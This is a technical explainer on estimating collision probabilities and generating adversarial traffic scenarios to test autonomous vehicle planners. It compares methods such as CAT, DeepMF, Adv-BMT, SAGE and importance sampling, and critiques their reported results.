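The collision probability v(s) from state s is 1 at a crash and 0 at a safe end of the run. In every other state, it is the average of the next states' values, weighted by the probability of each disturbance: v(s) = Σₓ p(x | s) · v(s′), where disturbance x leads from s to s′. *Dynamic programming* solves these equations by starting from the crash states, which ordinary simulation reaches only by chance. It then computes the values of the states one step earlier and repeats this until the values stop changing.

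The equations hold only if each disturbance leads to exactly one next state and the state includes everything that affects what happens next, including the planner's memory. If only crashes within eight seconds count, the state must also include the time left. With the 0.18-second steps that Corso and colleagues use, this makes the table of states about 44 times as large.

Suppose that in some state another vehicle makes a small disturbance with probability 0.01 and a large one with probability 0.001. Corso and colleagues give these probabilities to medium and major changes of speed. The small disturbance leads to a state with v = 0.1 and the large one to a state with v = 0.5. Without a disturbance, the tested car is safe. Then:

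v(s) = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0015

The large disturbance makes up only 9 percent of disturbances on the road but causes a third of the crashes. Each term in the sum is a move's exposure times its challenge, as in Feng and colleagues' criticality score.

### Sampling with exact and estimated values

Corso and colleagues choose each disturbance x with probability p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s). In the example, this gives the small disturbance a probability of two thirds, the large one a probability of one third, and an undisturbed step a probability of zero. The probabilities add up to 1 because v(s) is the sum of p(x | s) · v(s′) over all x.

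The values in the middle of a run cancel, so the rule produces each crashing run in proportion to its ordinary probability, as in the failure distribution. A run that ends safely has a final value of 0, so the rule never produces it.

With an exact v(s), therefore, every run crashes, and each kind of crash appears with the correct frequency. In practice testers have only an estimate, so the estimated products no longer add up to v(s), and testers divide by their sum instead. Only the relative sizes of the estimates matter, so halving all of them leaves the probability of choosing each disturbance unchanged. But if testers estimated 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the state after the large disturbance, they would choose that disturbance 9 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. An estimate of exactly 0 would be worse, because they would never choose a disturbance that leads to that state and would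 miss all the crashes that follow from it.

### Splitting the scene into pairs

Corso and colleagues tested the method at a T-junction where the tested car turns left onto a two-lane road. All vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model with added right-of-way rules. Each vehicle has 900 possible states in the table, which combine 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off. If the speeds run from 0 to the preferred 29 metres per second, the grid points are about 2 metres per second apart, while a major slowdown changes the speed by only 0.54 metres per second in one step. The program therefore has to estimate values between grid points. Doubling the number of positions and speeds would make the table for a pair of vehicles 16 times as large.

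For five vehicles, the researchers combine the estimates from the separate pairs:

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · vᵢ(s⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here vᵢ is the failure probability with vehicle i alone, and s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the state that describes the tested car and that vehicle. A small neural network sets the weights w in each state, and another supplies v_base, an estimate learned from scratch. To train them, the researchers run the full scene with the current ṽ guiding the disturbances. They weight each crash by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under this guidance, then adjust the networks to match the results. As ṽ improves, more runs end in a crash, so there are more crashes to train on.

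The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of the pairs' estimates cannot exceed the largest of them. In the five-future example, the collision probability is 0.0015 with A alone, 0.00059 with B alone, and 0.00209 with both, so v_base has to make up the difference. An estimate that is too low by the same factor everywhere would still lead to the right disturbances, but it would not be the correct collision probability.

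Four other vehicles with seven possible disturbances each would allow 2,401 combinations per step. Corso and colleagues let only one vehicle deviate per step, which leaves 28. Several vehicles can still deviate in turn, but not in the same step.

### Results with two and five cars

Corso and colleagues compared their method with three others. Plain simulation draws disturbances with their ordinary probabilities, uniform sampling gives all disturbances the same probability, and the cross-entropy method adjusts the probabilities towards those seen in dangerous runs. The table shows how many runs crashed and how probable the disturbances in those crashes were. The researchers report the second measure as an average logarithm, apparently per time step, and the table gives it converted back into a probability.

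| Method | Two cars: crash rate | Two cars: typical probability per step | Five cars: crash rate | Five cars: typical probability per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0.8% | 0.73 | 0.11% | 0.65 |
| Uniform sampling | 5.0% | 0.005 | 3.3% | 0.0006 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.64 | 0.27% | 0.65 |
| Estimated v(s) | 16.7% | 0.52 | 22.2% | 0.39 |

Corso and colleagues describe this as one to two orders of magnitude more failures than the importance sampling baselines. That is true of the cross-entropy method, since their method found 19 and 82 times as many failures, but it found only 3 and 7 times as many as uniform sampling. Its greater advantage over uniform sampling is that the failures it finds are more plausible. The difference between 0.52 and 0.005 per step multiplies to a factor of about 10²⁰ over ten steps.

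If v(s) were exact, every run that started where a crash was possible would crash, but only 17 and 22 percent of runs did. Either a crash was impossible from most starting positions or the estimates were rough, and the results do not show which.

The disturbance model also affects which crashes the search finds. Each disturbance lasts one step and is independent of the last. Braking sharply for 0.9 seconds takes five major slowdowns in a row, which have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, although real drivers brake this way regularly. A turn signal, however, needs only one disturbance, with probability 0.001, and then stays on. The search therefore probably overrepresents crashes that involve misleading signals. In the five-car crash that Corso and colleagues illustrate, a driver signals a turn but goes straight, and the tested car pulls out.

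The values v(s) apply to only one planner, so each new release of the software needs new ones. In his thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) combines the values from earlier versions using learned weights, as he did with the pairs of vehicles, so he needs fewer new simulations.

### Learning to sample failures without a table

More recent methods do not use v(s). In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, a neural network maps the state to the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the next disturbance from that curve. Training requires examples of failures, which are scarce at the start, so the method softens the boundary between failure and safety to let near-failures count too. In one test, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright. The trained network's disturbances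 push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning and produce falls to both sides, whereas the pendulum never fell in 200 ordinary runs.

A commercial planner is harder to test because outsiders cannot see its internal state. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's planner while another vehicle cut in. As disturbances, they added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs over 26 hours, whereas the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40 percent of its runs.

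They then trained two programs to choose the errors. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for probable failures, caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs but tended to repeat a single pattern. A diffusion model, which learns to generate whole sequences of errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Its errors were about as probable as those in ordinary runs, and its failures were more varied. Neither program matches the exact rule, under which every run crashes and the crashes occur in the right proportions. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could, so only five are evidence of a fault in the planner.

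### Simulating from many starting states

de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, estimate the probability of a crash by simulating from thousands of starting states and fitting a smooth function to the results. They apply the method to a car following another on a motorway, in four steps:

1. They describe the starting state by four numbers: the speed and acceleration of the car ahead, the speed of the car behind, and the logarithm of the gap.
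2. They estimate how the speed of the car ahead may develop over the next five seconds from 469,453 recorded moments of US motorway traffic.
3. They simulate the car behind at least ten times from each of 10,129 starting states, drawing a new future for the car ahead each time. The driver has a random reaction time and a random braking strength.
4. For any new state, they take a weighted average of the results, in which nearby starting states count most.

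The simulations take place in advance, so the estimate is quick enough to use while driving. The tester can also replace the driver model with a model of an automated car. The method does not require a table of transitions between states.

Ten runs per starting state are few. De Gelder and colleagues add runs until p(1 − p)/N is below 0.1, where p is the estimated crash probability and N is the number of runs. But p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, so ten runs are always enough under the rule as printed. In a scene with a collision probability of 0.00209, ten runs would contain no crash 98 percent of the time. To get more information from each run, the researchers record the smallest gap, or the speed difference in a crash, and smooth these values so that a near miss adds to the probability. The estimate for a rare crash then depends mostly on how wide the smoothing is, so the method is better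 suited to states that are already dangerous.

For a car driving at 25 metres per second, 20 metres behind one driving at 12, PRISMA gives a crash probability of about 14 percent. But if the car ahead keeps its speed and the driver behind brakes with the study's average full strength, the driver must start braking within 0.87 seconds to avoid a crash. With the study's reaction times, which average 0.92 seconds, about half of drivers would be too late. Smoothing probably explains part of the difference, because with the printed settings, a starting state with a gap of 148 metres gets 61 percent as much weight as one with the correct gap of 20 metres.

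De Gelder and colleagues tested whether the estimated risk moved in the expected direction at 100,000 points. The estimate rose with closing speed at more than 99 percent of them. As they acknowledge, this test does not measure accuracy, and an estimate that was three times too low everywhere would pass it. *PRISMA* also gives no guarantee for a whole region of starting states. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for such regions that hold for a finite number of simulations.

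The number of starting states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a scene with many road users is too large for a single function. De Gelder and colleagues suggest a separate estimate for each road user, combined as if collisions with them were independent:

P(any collision) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) · … · (1 − Pₙ)

For A and B in the five-future example, this gives 0.00209, which is correct to five decimal places. But suppose five pedestrians cross side by side, each with a collision probability of 0.1, and the car either stops for all of them or for none. The true probability of a collision is 0.1, while the formula gives 0.41.

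Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior*, instead consider every combination of the vehicles' futures, so that each combination counts as at most one accident. Five vehicles with 100 sampled futures each have 10¹⁰ combinations. Wagner and colleagues also assume that the tested car stays on its planned path and never reacts, so in their example 86 of 100 futures of a car 3.5 metres to the side lead to a collision. They correct for this by giving less weight to collisions that the tested car would still have time to avoid, and they call the result a threat level instead of a probability.

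### Copying the runs that come closest to a crash

To estimate the collision probability from one starting state, a tester can divide the path to a crash into levels. The computer starts many runs, called *particles*, from that state and stops each one when it reaches the first level. It discards the runs that never get there and copies the others until it has the original number again. The copies then continue towards the next level with new random events. If γₖ is the share of runs that reach level k from the level before, the estimated collision probability is the product γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γₘ over all m levels. If one run in ten succeeds at each of six levels, a few hundred runs per level can estimate a probability of one in a million.

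In the earlier example, suppose the first level is any disturbance and the second is a crash. Of 1,000 runs, about ten have the small disturbance and one has the large. After copying, about 909 runs descend from the small disturbance and 91 from the large, and about 91 and 45 of them crash. The estimate is 0.011 × 0.136 = 0.0015, which is correct. But there is a 37 percent chance that none of the original 1,000 runs has the large disturbance, and the estimate is then about 0.001, a third too low. If no run reaches a level, the estimate is zero.

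Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, used this method for two automated cars that move into the same free space from opposite sides. They drew six nested ellipses around each car, the smallest just enclosing it. Runs pass a level when the matching ellipses of the two cars touch. One car notices the other when the other enters a certain area, then takes a random time to decide whether to turn back. The researchers enlarged this area in small steps and, for each size, ran the particle method 100 times with 100 particles.

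| Awareness area, relative to the smallest ellipse | Particle estimate | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The collision probability falls by a factor of about 350 from the smallest area to the largest, although the area's edge moves by only 49 centimetres lengthwise and 18 centimetres sideways. Because the estimate is so sensitive, its accuracy depends on an accurate model of what the car can perceive.

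The zeros that Zaker and colleagues take as proof of the particle method's superiority mean that either the team used fewer plain runs for the larger areas or the particle estimate there is too high. A plain estimate of exactly 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ equals 79 crashes in a million, so it takes at least a million runs. If the particle estimate is right, a million runs at the next size should produce 7.6 crashes on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.05 percent.

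Copying a run helps only if the copies can then diverge by chance. If a program drew the car's reaction time once, at the start, every copy would share it and end much the same way. Zaker and colleagues therefore redraw the remaining waiting time at each level.

The levels also have to reflect danger, and distance is an imperfect measure of it. Cars passing safely in neighbouring lanes come very close, while a car about to run a red light may still be 60 metres away. Levels based on distance would copy the harmless run and might discard the dangerous one. The ideal levels would follow v(s) itself, so a rough estimate of v(s) from pairs of vehicles could be a better guide than distance.

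Finally, the simulator has to save a run midway and restart it from that point with the planner's memory intact. This is easy with a driver model made of a few equations, but it may be impossible with a commercial planner like the one Warner and colleagues tested. They did not modify that planner, and their programs exchanged messages with it.

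## Using the risk score to search for test cases

A tester turns a collision estimate into a test case by running the dangerous situation in a simulator and letting the planner respond. The tester can use the score to give the opponent its highest-scoring motion, sample many different dangerous motions, guide a program that generates traffic, or choose which recorded scenes to simulate. CAT and DeepMF use the highest-scoring motion.

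### CAT and DeepMF step by step

For CAT, Zhang and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Draw a recorded scene at random and take its first second as the current state.
2. Have the motion predictor propose 32 opponent paths for the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. Fetch the tested car's last five runs in this scene, each with its weight.
4. Check all 160 pairs of a path and a run for contact and score them, with CAT's discount for late collisions.
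5. For each path, add up the weighted scores of its five pairs and multiply the sum by the path's probability. Keep the path with the highest result.
6. Restart the simulator with the opponent on that path and let the tested car drive.
7. Store the new run for the next attack on this scene.

The old runs are used only to choose the attack. Whether the attack causes a crash depends on the new run, in which the tested car can brake or swerve. If none of the 160 pairs touches, every path scores zero, and the published procedure has no rule for that case.

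In DeepMF, Li and colleagues choose the opponent once and then plan its motion repeatedly:

1. Predict the opponent's possible paths from the current state.
2. For each path, predict how the tested car may react.
3. Check each pair for contact and choose the opponent's path with the formula.
4. Move the opponent along this path, and the tested car as its own planner decides, for one, two or four seconds.
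5. Update the current state and return to step 1.

Replanning lets the opponent correct a bad guess about the tested car's reaction.

### How often the attacks succeed

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE, an older method that adjusts the internal variables of a learned traffic model in small steps until a collision results. STRIVE caused crashes in 85 percent of the 100 test scenes with the replay planner, 82 percent with the Intelligent Driver Model and 66 percent with the learned policy, while CAT caused crashes in 91, 86 and 69 percent. These gaps of three to six scenes could be due to chance. STRIVE also took 153 seconds per scene and CAT took 3.3, a difference too large to be chance. Generating a fresh attack for each of 10,000 training runs would take about 18 days with STRIVE and 9 hours with CAT.

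Li and colleagues tested DeepMF on 1,500 Waymo scenes with two planners. The impact speeds and times in the table are for the replay planner.

| DeepMF plans | Crashes, replay | Crashes, Intelligent Driver Model | Relative speed at impact | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 88% | 84% | 5.7 m/s | 1.4 s |
| Every 4 seconds | 87% | 87% | 5.4 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Every 2 seconds | 91% | 86% | 5.0 m/s | 2.3 s |
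| Every second | 93% | 88% | 4.2 m/s | 3.6 s |

Replanning adds only four or five percentage points. With the replay planner, the gain probably comes from shorter predictions, since a path predicted one second ahead is more accurate than one predicted eight seconds ahead. It cannot come from responding to evasive action, because that planner never takes any. Replanning also makes the crashes milder. Relative speed falls from 5.7 to 4.2 metres per second, which removes nearly half of the crash energy, so a tester who cares about injuries may prefer the version that plans once.

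Li and colleagues also measured realism in four ways. Two measures compare the attacker's accelerations with those of human drivers, and two compare the shapes of the paths. One of the path measures is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. With the replay planner, it was 11.9 for DeepMF, 94.9 for STRIVE and 20.0 for a random search over steering and acceleration. DeepMF also did best on the other three measures. However, such statistics can miss a manoeuvre that makes no sense where it happens, because braking hard produces the same accelerations on an empty road as behind a queue.

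The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 34 percent of scenes in the random search. Li and colleagues give no crash rate for unchanged traffic, so we can't tell how many of these crashes the search caused. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the same planner crashed in 34 percent of unchanged scenes.

### One attack method, four sets of results

A collision rate depends on the planner, the scenes and the attack. Later studies have used CAT as a baseline, and their results show how much the planner and the scenes matter. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran CAT on 500 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, apparently with the tested car following its recorded path. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which introduced ADV-0, also used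 Waymo scenes.

| Who tested CAT | Replay | Intelligent Driver Model | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 91% | 86% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues | 47% | not tested | not tested |
| Nie and colleagues | 95% | not listed | 30% |
| ADV-0 researchers | 90% | 43% | 37% |

Liu and colleagues do not explain why their figure is so low. Zhang and colleagues used only scenes in which the dataset marks a vehicle as interacting with the recorded car, whereas a random scene may contain no vehicle that can reach that car.

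For the learned policy, the crash rate falls from 69 percent to 30 or 37 percent, probably because the researchers trained different policies. The Intelligent Driver Model's rate halves even though the model is a fixed formula. Its settings or the scenes must have differed, since it also crashed less often in unchanged traffic, in 19 percent of the ADV-0 scenes against 34 percent of Zhang and colleagues'. CAT therefore added 24 points to this planner's crash rate in the ADV-0 test and 52 in Zhang and colleagues'.

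A tester comparing planners has to use the same attack and scenes for each. Li and colleagues did this with CCFM, the crash generator that picks its opponent by hand-written rules. Their attacks led to a crash in 52 percent of scenes with the Intelligent Driver Model, 46 percent with a planner that follows the lane map and 36 percent with PDM, a planner with explicit collision avoidance. The ranking of the planners is informative, although the percentages would change with a different attack.

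### Taking the top path or drawing from the posterior

Choosing the highest-scoring path is fast, but it gives the same path every time for a given scene. Liu and colleagues used each method to generate six attacks per scene and measured how far apart the six were. The distance was zero for CAT because its rule has no random element.

A tester can instead draw motions at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose the tester runs the five-future scene 1,000 times under each rule, and the tested car reacts anew in each run.

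| Rule for the motion | Crashes | Hard cut-in by A | Gentle cut-in by A | Hard braking by B | Moderate braking by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on the road | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Highest score | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw from the posterior | 125 | 96 | 5 | 24 | 0.1 |

Drawing motions from the posterior produces over a third fewer crashes than always testing the top-scoring motion, but it finds failures with B that the other method misses. The hard cut-in accounts for 77 percent of the crashes found this way, although its true share is 48 percent, because the crash probability counts twice, once in choosing the motion and again in the run. To get the true shares, the tester also has to draw the tested car's random reactions from the posterior, which means sampling whole failed runs.

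Delecki and colleagues search for failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method guided by slopes. The program starts with a sequence of disturbances and calculates how a small change to each one would alter the probability of the run and its distance from failure. It then moves a long way in a promising direction, with some randomness so that it doesn't just end up at the single most probable failure. A safe run would normally have probability zero, which gives no slope to follow, so the researchers use a narrow bell curve to smooth the boundary between safe and failed runs.

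In the driving test, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, and small accelerations by the pedestrian. About ten of 20,000 ordinary runs ended in a collision, compared with 78 percent of 20,000 runs from the sampler. The sampler took 40 minutes and the ordinary runs took 3, but the sampler still found far more collisions per minute, although neighbouring samples tend to be similar. It also found collisions in which the pedestrian changes course, while the two comparison methods found only those caused by sensor errors.

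The method has two weaknesses. It needs a simulator and a planner whose calculations it can differentiate, which rules out most commercial software. The number of samples in each group of failures may also depend on where the samplers started. The researchers start many samplers in different places to cover separate groups, but if half began among A's crashes and half among B's, and none crossed over, the result would be 50 percent each instead of 72 and 28.

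Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, avoid the need for slopes. Their program, DiFS, only has to run the simulator and measure how close each run came to failure:

1. Run thousands of simulations with ordinary disturbances.
2. Set a threshold that the most dangerous half of the runs meet.
3. Train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into new examples, to produce disturbances for any requested distance from failure.
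4. Ask the model for disturbances between the threshold and outright failure, and simulate them.
5. Set a new threshold from these runs and repeat until it reaches failure.

The thresholds resemble the levels in the particle method of Zaker and colleagues. Because the model learns how disturbances relate to danger, it can try to generate cases more dangerous than any it was trained on. In a simple two-dimensional problem, this cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

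In one test, a car crosses an intersection while another turns into its lane, and the first car observes the second with some error. Six million runs of ordinary simulation, which took 4.2 days on one processor core, gave an estimated failure probability of 2 in 10,000. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs, in which ordinary simulation would find about 20 failures.

Delecki and colleagues used a simulated moon lander to compare adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable failure, with DiFS, which samples many failures. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91 percent of its runs, and DiFS in 67 percent. They also took 1,000 failures from an enormous set of ordinary runs and checked how many resembled a failure that each method had found. Adaptive stress testing covered 3 percent of them, and DiFS covered 88 percent. DiFS took hours to train, so it is better suited to studying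 one situation thoroughly, while CAT can attack a thousand scenes in an hour.

### Steering a traffic generator

A traffic generator can produce motions that are missing from a fixed list of paths, and a tester can guide it towards a crash at different points in the formula.

Liu and colleagues' program, Adv-BMT, starts with the crash. It picks a moment on the tested car's recorded path and places another vehicle in contact with the car, at a random angle and speed. A network then predicts backwards, half a second at a time, how that vehicle could have arrived there. Each step uses one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. In terms of the formula, the program fixes the tested car's motion and the collision, and fills in the other vehicle's motion.

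On the 500 random scenes, 100 percent of Adv-BMT's attacks led to a collision, compared with 47 percent for CAT, 53 percent for STRIVE and 58 percent for SEAL, which trains an attacker to drive with human-like skills. Adv-BMT's design guarantees a collision if the attacked car stays on its recorded path, so the result is little evidence of how the attacks would fare against a car that brakes. Adv-BMT's six attacks per scene also differed clearly from one another, but this variety comes from the random crash angles and times the researchers chose, so it does not show which crashes are common on the road.

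Adv-BMT took 1.02 seconds per scene and STRIVE took 9.5. But Zhang and colleagues had measured 153 seconds for STRIVE, and Li and colleagues measured 188 in the DeepMF tests. Running times from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only ratios within one experiment are of much use.

CCFM works forwards but also imposes the crash. Its generator, like a diffusion model, turns noise into a sequence of accelerations and turning rates in several small steps. After each step, the program makes the smallest change to the sequence that will cause the opponent to hit the tested car at a chosen place, angle and speed. It then mixes some of the original noise back in, because a strong early correction would pull the motion away from normal driving.

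The more common approach, soft guidance, adds a gentle push towards a collision at each step. Li and colleagues compared it with the hard constraint on the nuScenes dataset. The unsteered generator led to a crash in 8.2 percent of scenes, soft guidance in 10.2 percent and the hard constraint in 46.4 percent. On the nuPlan dataset, the hard constraint reached 83.1 percent. The hard constraint does not guarantee a crash because the program corrects the opponent's plan using a forecast of the tested car's motion, and the car drives itself and may not follow that forecast.

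Nie and colleagues' method, SAGE, changes the traffic prior by retraining a motion predictor twice, once to prefer dangerous paths and once to prefer realistic ones. Both versions learn to rank any path that obeys the map above any path that doesn't. The tester then blends the two networks by averaging their weights, and can adjust the blend to move from mild to aggressive traffic without further training. The table gives crash rates at three settings, with CAT and a hand-written attack rule for comparison. The last column is a penalty for crossing road lines, measured with the replay planner.

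| Attack | Crashes, replay | Crashes, learned policy | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, danger weight 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, danger weight 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.1 |
| CAT | 95% | 30% | 9.1 |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 66% | 7.7 |

Against a replayed car, which cannot react, CAT causes clearly more crashes than SAGE. Against the learned policy, CAT's lead shrinks to two points, and SAGE produces far fewer road-rule violations. Raising the danger setting from 0 to 0.5 triples the replayed car's crashes but hardly affects the learned policy, which can apparently avoid moderately aggressive traffic.

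ADV-0 uses the tested car's reward in place of the collision likelihood. It estimates that reward from stored runs, much as CAT estimates collisions, and draws a path with a probability that rises as the reward falls. It also keeps retraining the path generator to propose low-reward paths more often. The sampling formula omits the traffic prior, which is correct only if the generator proposes each path as often as its prior probability requires. With a short list of deliberately different paths, like CAT's 32, a rare swerve would be as likely to be drawn as a common lane change with the same reward.

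ADV-0 improves slightly on CAT, reaching 91.1 percent against 90.1 with replay, 45.8 against 43.1 with the Intelligent Driver Model, and 40.7 against 36.8 with a learned policy. It also finds failures that CAT does not search for, such as a car that stalls at an intersection.

The researchers tested how well stored runs predict the response of a car that can react, which matters for CAT too. They simulated 12,800 attacks in full. Using the stored runs, they picked the worse of two candidate attacks 80 percent of the time, and the truly worst attack was among their top four 84 percent of the time. The car's average reward was 29.9 under the attacks they picked and 27.6 under the truly worst ones. A tester with some computing time to spare could therefore use stored runs to shortlist four attacks and simulate only those.

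Diffusion models usually need many steps to turn noise into motion. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that needs only a few, because it starts from the average and spread of a motion predictor's proposals instead of from pure noise. The model generates the motions of all surrounding vehicles together, so it uses a joint prior instead of a separate one for each vehicle. To create dangerous traffic, the program alternates between changing the attackers' plans to make things worse for the tested car and changing the tested car's plan so that it can escape. This estimates how an ideal evader would react, not how the planner under test would.

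### Ranking recorded scenes

A tester can also use the score to choose which recorded scenes to run, without changing the traffic in them. CAT takes 3.3 seconds per scene, so scoring 100,000 scenes would take about four days on one machine. Planning once per scene with DeepMF would take less than two days. Simple measurements on the recorded paths take even less computing time.

The ADV-0 researchers used such measurements to select a set of real test scenes. They kept a scene if it met any of these conditions:

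- The *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed or direction, fell below 0.4 seconds.
- The *post-encroachment time*, the delay between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, fell below 1 second.
- A vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, or its acceleration changed faster than 4 metres per second cubed.
- The paths belonged to a rare type.

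They then ran learned policies on these scenes with traffic that reacted. Policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for those trained with CAT and 90 percent for those trained on ordinary recordings. The measure excludes collisions, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by colliding more often.

Every motion found by screening recordings really happened, so the tester does not have to ask whether a driver would behave that way. But screening can find only the situations that the recordings contain, and measurements of the recorded paths, like those used in the 2025 work on filtering the Waymo data, find only danger that came close to happening. Like DeepMF's labels, they would miss the car waiting at a red light. A score based on predicted motions can find it if the predictor proposes running the light.

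Running a highly ranked scene also may not produce a crash. The five-future scene would end safely in 479 of 480 ordinary runs. Screening therefore works best as a first stage, for choosing which scenes to test with the slower methods.

### Training on the cases found

Developers also use the dangerous cases to improve the driving policy. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on 400 recorded scenes and another on the same scenes with CAT's attacks, which they updated as the policy learned. In 100 other scenes with CAT attacks, the second policy crashed in 28 percent, compared with 43 percent for the first. In unchanged traffic, the rates were 13 and 20 percent. Training on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded drives helped less, leaving the crash rate under attack at 37 percent. A hand-written rule brought that rate down to 30 percent, but the policy drove too cautiously and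 completed less of its route.

The policy trained on CAT's attacks also faced them in the test. Nie and colleagues checked whether such training carries over to other attacks. Their CAT-trained policy crashed in 30 percent of CAT's scenes and 39 percent of scenes from a hand-written rule. A policy trained on the rule crashed in 35 percent of CAT's scenes and 29 percent of the rule's. SAGE's policy crashed in 31 and 33 percent, nearly as low as the policy trained on each attack. A policy trained without attacks crashed in 45 and 46 percent, so training on each kind of attack also reduced crashes under the others.

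### Signs that a search has gone wrong

Testers should worry when a search keeps producing the same crash. CAT's identical attacks are an obvious case, but labels can also hide repetition. When Li and colleagues set CCFM to produce only cut-ins, just 4.6 percent of the events were cut-ins. Requests for side collisions succeeded 15 percent of the time, head-on collisions 16 percent, and rear-end collisions 71 percent. A tester therefore has to classify crashes by the type that occurred, not the type requested.

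Another sign is a large share of crashes in which the opponent hits the tested car from behind, as in half of CCFM's collisions. In a similar case from the pedestrian test by Delecki and colleagues, the pedestrian walks into a car that has already stopped. These collisions may count as failures without pointing to anything an engineer could repair.

Some attacks also use paths that no driver would take. Nie and colleagues describe attackers that spin on the spot or turn in ways no car could. When they removed the map rule from SAGE's training, the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. In Adv-BMT, the easiest way for an attacker to reach a chosen crash point is to wait there. Liu and colleagues reject attackers that hardly move or that turn too sharply, but 39 percent of Adv-BMT's attackers still hit other traffic, compared with 27 percent of CAT's.

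A high collision rate does not rule out any of these problems. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the hand-written rule caused the most crashes, with a collision rate of 66 percent for the learned policy. But its penalty for physically implausible motion was about 114, compared with 3.0 for CAT and 2.5 for SAGE.

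## Turning found collisions into a crash rate

CAT caused a collision in 91 of 100 scenes with the replay planner, but we can't infer from this how often the same car would crash on the road. The figure depends on the scenes and the strength of the attack, and it doesn't account for how often real drivers make the attacking move. A collision counts the same whether drivers make the swerve that caused it once in a thousand miles or once in a billion.

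Testers can still estimate a road crash rate from such runs if they know how much more often each dangerous move occurs in the test than in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling uses this ratio to reduce the weight of each crash in the estimate.

### Weighting each crash

Let p(x) be the probability that case x arises in ordinary traffic, and q(x) the probability that the tester runs it. The estimate from n runs is:

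P(C | X) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[run j ends in a collision], with wⱼ = p(xⱼ) / q(xⱼ)

Case x makes up a share q(x) of the runs, and each of its crashes is weighted by p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels, so the case contributes in proportion to its ordinary probability p(x). This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that one test may come out too high or too low, but the average over many repeated tests approaches the true crash rate.

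The table applies this to 1,000 runs of the five-future example, with futures drawn from the posterior.

| Future | Probability on the road | Share of test runs | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts in hard | 0.005 | 48% | 0.01045 | 95.7 | 1.00 |
| A cuts in gently | 0.025 | 24% | 0.1045 | 4.8 | 0.50 |
| B brakes hard | 0.005 | 24% | 0.0209 | 23.9 | 0.50 |
| B brakes moderately | 0.045 | 4% | 1.045 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
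| Total | | 100% | | 124.5 | 2.09 |

The raw crash rate is 12.4 percent, but the weighted rate, which is the true collision probability, is 2.09 in 1,000. The tester can leave out the scenario in which both cars drive normally because it never leads to a crash.

The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every case that can occur on the road and end in a crash. For example, a tester who runs only A's hard cut-in gets 200 crashes in 1,000 runs, each with a weight of 0.005. The estimate is then 0.001, less than half the true rate, and more runs will not correct it.

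### How many runs the estimate needs

The *relative standard error* is the typical error of an estimate divided by the true value. For rare crashes in ordinary traffic, getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, or 47,700 runs in the example. Other ways of choosing the futures take far fewer runs.

| How the tester chooses the future | Runs for a 10% error | Crashes in those runs |
|---|---|---|
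| As on the road | 47,700 | 100 |
| From the posterior | 3,730 | 464 |
| In proportion to prior × √(crash chance) | 1,910 | 139 |
| Always A's hard cut-in | never reaches the true rate | |

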